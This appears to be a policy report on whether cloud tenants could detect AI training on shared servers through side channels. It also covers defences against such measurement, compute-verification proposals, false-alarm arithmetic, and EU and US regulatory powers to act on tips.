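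Separate memory controllers are the best-tested protection for tenants who share a server. On the server that Song and colleagues rented, the detection AUC was 0.955 when the neighbour used the same controller and 0.551 when it used the other one, which is too close to chance to count as detection. Attaching tenants' accelerators to different processors would probably also avoid the PCIe contention that Tian and colleagues measured. But a server with two processors could then hold only two tenants who distrust each other, and the temperature effect that Giechaskiel and colleagues found would remain.

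Future hardware could make separation harder. Tan and colleagues warn that some designs connect all the devices in a rack through shared PCIe switches, which would give an observer many more devices to probe.

### Hiding the signal

If tenants have to share hardware, the developer can try to make its traffic less informative. Song and colleagues did this by padding a job that used little memory so that it looked like one that used a lot. Although the observer could retrain its detector with the defence in place, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.70 with 64 MB of padding and to 0.47 with 256 MB. It scored 0.49 when the two jobs were identical, so 256 MB of padding reduced it to guessing.

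The test was small, with about 33 trials per condition, so the observer's true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 0.56. It also covered only the size of the footprint. If a job stopped its padding when it finished, an observer could still tell how long it had run, and the amount of traffic still affects the delay once the footprint is large.

Fang and colleagues propose inserting random delays and bursts of traffic between the accelerator and the host. This could obscure a brief event, such as a model producing one short answer, but it should work less well for training, which repeats the same cycle for weeks. An observer can average readings across those cycles, and averaging 10,000 readings reduces independent random noise a hundredfold.

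Random delays could also slow training, and Tan and colleagues warn that the slowdown could be significant. The problem is worse in a large synchronised run, because every server waits for the slowest. If 2,000 servers each added a random delay of up to 10 milliseconds to every step, the average delay would be 5 milliseconds, but the slowest server would almost always add nearly 10 and hold up the whole run by that much.

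Providers could instead try to prevent the measurements. Tan and colleagues considered blocking access to precise clocks, but ordinary programs use these clocks too, and an observer can find other ways to keep time. The PCIe switches were not programmable, so they could not check for suspicious requests, and Intel's traffic counters did not cover what happened inside the switches. Tan and colleagues think giving some traffic priority on the switch might help, but they did not test this.

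Cloud contracts could also protect developers, since they commonly forbid customers to test or interfere with other customers' systems. But such a rule may not cover someone who only times transfers of their own data, and a provider would struggle to enforce it. Fang and colleagues assume that providers would not shut down their measuring program, because its traffic looks normal. The neighbour may not notice the measuring either. In one test by Song and colleagues, a language model generated 3.06 tokens per second whether or not the observer was measuring. A verifier who wanted to measure from a neighbouring rental would be wise to get the provider's written permission.

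Physical emissions need different defences. Xiao and colleagues found that a busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the computer lowered the accuracy of identifying a model's layers from 97.1% to 88.4%. Deliberate jamming might do more, but it could disrupt nearby wireless networks. They also suggest running decoy models on the same GPU, which would slow the real one.

### What confidential computing hides

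Confidential computing aims to protect a customer's data even from the company that operates the server. Wang and Oswald describe NVIDIA's version as combining encrypted memory with isolated execution, which keeps other programs out of a protected job. The processor encrypts the customer's part of main memory and the data it exchanges with the GPU over the host link.

Encryption does not shrink the data or hide when it moves. In the earlier example, Ben's 0.8 GB would still be about 0.8 GB after encryption, and Ana's copy would still take longer. The extra work of encryption may change the timing of the traffic, so old reference traces might stop matching, but an observer could record new ones.

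Confidential computing might happen to protect against leaks through the memory controller. Song and colleagues found no signal there when the neighbour's transfers went through an intermediate buffer in main memory, and NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode uses such buffers for its encrypted transfers. But Song and colleagues did not test that mode, and the buffers would not prevent contention on a shared PCIe link.

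Confidential computing does not hide a GPU's power use, because the GPU must decrypt data before computing with it, and its arithmetic units then draw current as usual. NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from what the mode protects against, and according to Monfared and colleagues, that exclusion also covers side channels.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says that the protection can also slow machine learning substantially, especially training that uses a lot of data. A frontier developer might accept a small slowdown to keep its weights from a cloud provider, but it would have no reason to accept one to hide from other customers, because it doesn't share its servers with any.

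### Blocking neighbours but not verifiers

A developer can protect itself by not sharing servers with other customers, which completely removes the signal a neighbour could pick up. A verifier with permission could still use a current probe or a site meter, so refusing to share servers doesn't prevent inspection.

Defences that change the signal are a bigger problem for verification. Decoy jobs change the power trace for an inspector as much as for a spy, and random delays could blur the regular cycle that helps a classifier recognise training. A verifier would need to know which of these defences a developer was using, and might want to test its instruments with those defences switched on.

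Telemetry is a harder case because a neighbour may be able to read the same data as the operator. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* describes an attack, Veiled Pathways, in which a tenant in one MIG partition identified a language model in another by reading the GPU's PCIe throughput. Rahman and Tajdari use PCIe traffic, among other readings, to detect training. Power readings have the same weakness because the A100 reports power for the whole chip, so a tenant in one partition can see the effect of work in another.

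After *Energon*, NVIDIA recommended disabling telemetry on GPUs that use MIG or confidential computing. If a provider disables it for everyone, the operator can no longer use these readings to recognise training. Restricting only tenants' access would be better for verification. NVIDIA's driver update already allows this for the NVLink performance counters that Zhang and colleagues used. If providers also restricted tenants' access to power, temperature and PCIe readings, the operator could still collect them and pass them on to a verifier.

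## What verification needs, and whether a neighbour could supply it

Researchers have proposed many ways for a verifier to check how developers use large amounts of compute, including chips that log their own activity, records from cloud providers, power meters, inspections and whistleblower programmes. None of the main proposals relies on a cloud customer timing a neighbour's traffic. The proposals still help in judging such a customer's evidence, because they specify what a verifier must establish before accusing a developer of breaking a rule.

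### Accounting for every chip

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips keep a record of what they do. Every so often, a chip's firmware would save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the hyperparameters and intermediate copies of the model. An inspector would choose chips at random, collect their snapshots and ask the developer for the transcript behind each one. The two sides would then securely check that training according to the transcript produces those weights. The developer would hand over hashes, which are short codes that are calculated from a file but do not reveal its contents, so the inspector would not need to see the weights or the data.

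Inspecting a sample is enough because a large run uses many chips. If a banned run used 1% of a company's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one chip from the run 95% of the time. If it used 0.1%, the inspector would need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. The company could evade this by keeping some chips off the list, so Shavit also wants governments to track chips from the factory onwards. A neighbour can't take a random sample, because the provider decides which server it runs on.

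Scher and Thiergart describe a method that starts from a data centre's total chip-hours. The data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, let a verifier check it, and show that too few hours remain unexplained for a violation. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million. If the operator can prove what the chips did for 15 million of those hours, the remaining 6.6 million are too few for such a run. The verifier would still have to add up the unexplained hours at other sites, since a developer could spread one run over several.

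The verifier could check the register by repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart also consider classifying work from non-invasive readings such as power use, but they expect this to be difficult when a state is trying to hide something. Temporary access to the code would make it easier by providing correctly labelled examples. They see more promise in limiting the data connections of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that a chatbot's answers can get out but the gradients for a larger training run cannot. They think physical inspections can often take the place of technology that isn't ready.

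Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking the work that operators declare and ruling out undeclared work, including work at hidden data centres. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

A neighbour's covert measurement would fit best under national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think that a state may be able to gather intelligence without anyone's agreement, but that third parties would find such intelligence harder to verify. A country that secretly rented part of a server and recorded a suspicious trace would need to convince others that the trace was genuine and came from that server.

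### Cloud providers and divided runs

Many developers rent their hardware, so the companies that rent it out are an obvious source of evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares cloud providers with banks, which must know who their customers are and can ask them to explain suspicious transactions. In 2024 it judged that providers could probably confirm the identity of large customers and recognise large jobs, both inference and pre-training (the main stage of training), and that they could estimate how many operations a job used. They could not check details of the code or data without looking at them.

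A developer might divide a run among several providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Ansari gives an example from an analysis by the research organisation RAND. The training run for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, but a developer could in theory present it as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations each.

Seferis and Fist's case for detecting training runs divided among providers assumes that every provider can recognise training on its own servers. Even if they can, somebody still has to connect the parts. According to research cited by Ansari, this is challenging unless providers share information, and *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends standard reports that authorities could combine. A neighbour would be in a much weaker position than any provider, because it could observe only one server's share of one part.

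Ansari's own review rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use and considers how well each would suit domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a wider treaty and self-regulation. Inference by a neighbouring tenant is not among the 20.

The review also identified two gaps in the evidence that later studies have partly filled. As of April 2026, no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp have since tested a probe on one real GPU, and Kimpson and colleagues have used simulation to estimate false-alarm rates for a site's power meter.

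The other gap was that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against developers who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari did this two months later with 20 families of disguise. They left each family out of the classifier's training data in turn, then tested the classifier on it. Average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with inside knowledge of the classifier. No comparable study has tested a neighbour's timings against disguised training.

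### What the evidence has to establish

A verifier needs seven things to show that a particular developer has broken a compute rule, including coverage of all the chips that could take part, because a developer would otherwise move the work to unmonitored chips. It also needs authentic readings, since even a perfect classifier is useless on a forged recording.

The verifier also needs error rates measured on the kind of hardware and work it will inspect. Rates from one laboratory may not hold in another. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their recordings, using 25 features instead of 30 and a much lower sampling rate. The rebuilt version was 90.8% accurate, compared with the 97% they had reported.

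Detecting a training run on a server is of little use until the verifier knows which developer was using the server, and a developer could rent through several accounts. Checking a run against a compute threshold also requires estimating its total compute, which means adding up work across servers, sites and months.

The last two requirements are lawful access and confidentiality. A verifier that broke a contract or a law to get a reading may be unable to use it as evidence, and will find it hard to ask for more. Developers are unlikely to accept a system that exposes their models to competitors. Shavit says any practical design must have a low risk of leaking weights, data or hyperparameters, keep costs limited, and resist cheating by government hackers.

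Some rules would require more than these seven. Shavit points out that training a beneficial model and training one for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. For example, if a rule bans certain training data, a verifier can't tell from traffic or power measurements whether a developer has complied.

### Four possible observers

| Requirement | Neighbour | Cloud provider | Verifier with an instrument on site | Remote observer |
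|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One server, chosen by the provider | All of its own servers | Every chip or site with an instrument | Many large sites, in little detail |
| Authentic readings | Makes its own, but the operator controls its placement | Good against customers, poor if the provider is the suspect | Good if nobody can tamper with the instrument | Good for its own images |
| Known error rates | None for training against other work | Tested on up to eight GPUs | Tested on one GPU, simulated for a site | None for training |
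| Attribution | No | Yes, from customer accounts | The site's operator, but not always the customer | The site's owner at best |
| Total compute | No | Good estimate from chip-hours | Rough estimate | Rough upper limit |
| Lawful access | Uncertain | Yes, though privacy law may limit sharing | With consent or legal authority | Usually, for images |
| Confidentiality | Could expose the developer to competitors | Depends on how the provider protects its records | Depends on what leaves the instrument | Exposes little |

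The cloud provider is best placed to supply what verification needs, as long as it is independent of the developer and does not want to protect an important customer. It knows who rents each server and for how long, and the telemetry it can collect is the only kind considered here that researchers have tested on many types of real GPU.

An on-site instrument is the natural choice when the operator cannot be trusted, but a verifier would still need records or inspections to learn the customer's name or get a good estimate of total compute.

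A remote observer could use satellite images, infrared cameras or a utility's records. Ansari reports that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, and that analysts can convert energy use into a rough number of operations. A 100 MW site could run about 70,000 H100s, assuming 1.4 kW for each GPU and its share of the other equipment, and those chips could perform 10^25 operations in about four days. The site is therefore capable of a large training run, but it might equally be running climate simulations. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which they think may be hard to find.

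The neighbour's one real strength is that its timings don't pass through the operator's sensors. But it is the only one of the four that cannot observe a developer who rents whole servers. Even if it recognised training perfectly, it would see only about 1/400 of a run that reaches the EU threshold in 90 days.

### How often an alarm would be right

The earlier example of 1,000 traces used made-up error rates, but real ones exist for classification using operators' telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. A neighbour has much less information, so these figures probably overstate how well it would do.

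Suppose a verifier checks 100,000 cases, each a single reading from one GPU, and one case in 1,000 is training. The classifier flags 99 of the 100 training cases. It also wrongly flags 3,057 of the other 99,900 cases (3.06%). Only 99 of the 3,156 alarms, about 3%, are correct.

The result depends heavily on how common training is:

| Cases that are training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
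|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |

The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p)),

where r is the recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of cases that are training. When p is small, almost everything depends on f. Raising the recall from 98.9% to 100% would barely change the first row.

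If one case in 1,000 is training, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.011% for 90% of alarms to be right. Even showing that a classifier was this accurate would be hard, because a tester would need about 27,000 independent non-training cases without a false alarm to be 95% confident of it. Rahman and Tajdari's dataset, which is large for this field, has 537 non-training runs.

A correct alarm may also be irrelevant to the verifier. On a cloud where one case in ten is training, most of that training will be lawful work such as fine-tuning a small model. If one training case in 1,000 belonged to an undeclared frontier run, about ten of the 12,644 alarms in the last row would come from such a run. The classifier could not pick out those ten, because it doesn't estimate the size of a run or identify the developer.

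### When repeated readings help

One remedy is to take several readings before acting. If the errors are independent, each alarm multiplies the odds that a case is training by about 32 (the detection rate of 0.989 divided by the false-alarm rate of 0.0306). If one case in 1,000 is training, the probability rises to 3% after one alarm, 51% after two and 97% after three.

Errors are independent if a false alarm on one reading does not make a false alarm on the next more likely. Independence is a fair assumption for random sensor noise, but a bad one if the classifier mistakes a certain type of job for training, because that job will look much the same a minute later.

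Suppose one ordinary job in 200 always looks like training and the classifier makes no other lasting mistakes. Watching for longer will remove the random false alarms, but not the ones those jobs cause. If one job in 1,000 is training, only about one persistent alarm in six will come from training. To tell which ones do, the verifier needs a different kind of evidence, such as the customer's explanation or a look at the code.

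The current-probe classifier mistook all the prompt reading in Kimpson's recordings for training, so repeating the measurement a thousand times would not have corrected the error.

Kimpson and colleagues' rule for combining power readings has the same weakness. It compares each new five-minute window with 5,000 simulated windows in which the main job is inference. If a share p of the simulated windows score at least as high, the new window gets a value of 1 ÷ (2√p). The rule multiplies the values of successive windows and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

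An unremarkable window, with p = 0.5, multiplies the product by about 0.7, so the product normally shrinks on a site without a large training run. A window with p = 0.05 multiplies it by about 2.2. If windows are independent, low p-values are rare enough that the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1% however long the verifier watches. But a harmless load with a steady rhythm might give p = 0.05 in every window. The product would then pass 1,000 in the ninth window, after 45 minutes.

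Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms at a real facility could be correlated, for example because the same background work runs for weeks. They say a verifier should calibrate the rule on readings from that facility. They also note that some lawful inference might have a training-like rhythm, such as a group of servers that only reads prompts or a large batch of evaluations.

A neighbour would be especially exposed to this problem. A week of timings from one server may all come from the same job on the same hardware, so it could amount to little more than one observation. The neighbour also can't calibrate its detector by asking the developer to stop training for an hour.

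### A neighbour's trace as a tip

The best case for using a neighbour's trace is that it could justify an investigation without having to prove anything itself. A tax office can similarly open an audit because of one odd figure, and the audit settles the matter. *Governing Through the Cloud* makes a similar comparison, and suggests that regulators could make spot checks after a suspicious event, or ask a provider to verify particular facts given credible evidence that someone had trained an advanced model.

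As a way to choose which cases to check, a tip that is right 3% of the time is quite good. If one case in 1,000 is training, a verifier picking cases at random has to check about 1,000 to find one. With the alarms from the worked example, the verifier has to check about 32. That might be a reasonable amount of work if each check only means asking the provider for billing records. A neighbour could also supply the tip without warning the operator, which would matter if the operator was likely to destroy evidence.

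The figure of 32 comes from telemetry rather than a neighbour's timings. If a neighbour's detector caught 80% of training and wrongly flagged 20% of other work, only about one alarm in 250 would be correct. Nobody can say whether 32 or 250 is closer to the truth until someone measures how well a neighbour's detector separates training from other work.

Tips would also be mostly about small, lawful training runs, because frontier developers normally rent or own whole servers and so rarely have neighbours. The verifier would learn nothing from a lack of tips about a frontier developer, but might still find it reassuring.

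It is also hard to find a situation in which a neighbour would be the best available source. If the provider cooperates, its records already show which customers have thousands of GPUs. If the provider is helping to hide the run, it can keep strangers off those servers. The remaining case in which a neighbour might be the best source is one where the provider neither helps nor interferes and the developer has spread its work across shared machines, despite the good reasons not to.

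Whistleblowers are a better source of tips in most respects. An employee can name the developer and the model, and may know how large the run is. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement. They are unsure how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

A competitor could also abuse anonymous technical tips by inventing a trace, or reporting a real but innocent one, to subject a rival to a disruptive inspection. To guard against this, a verifier would have to repeat the measurement, but the provider might have moved the job by then. The least risky way to use a neighbour's trace would be as a minor reason, alongside other evidence, to ask the provider a question.

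### Who could act on a tip

A tip is only useful to somebody with the power to follow it up, which in the EU is the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web reported that month. It can also fine the companies that supply them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore respond to a tip by examining the model. But the Act's threshold relies on self-reported figures, so a developer that conceals a whole run might not come to the Commission's attention.

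The United States has several proposals but no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | Main difference |
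|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government staff inside AI companies | Safety standards set by the government, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating compute directly. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to set and keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input, so CAISI might need a way to check how much a company was using. Government evaluators inside the company could ask for chip-hour records or have a meter installed, so they would have little use for a neighbour's timings.

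According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect.
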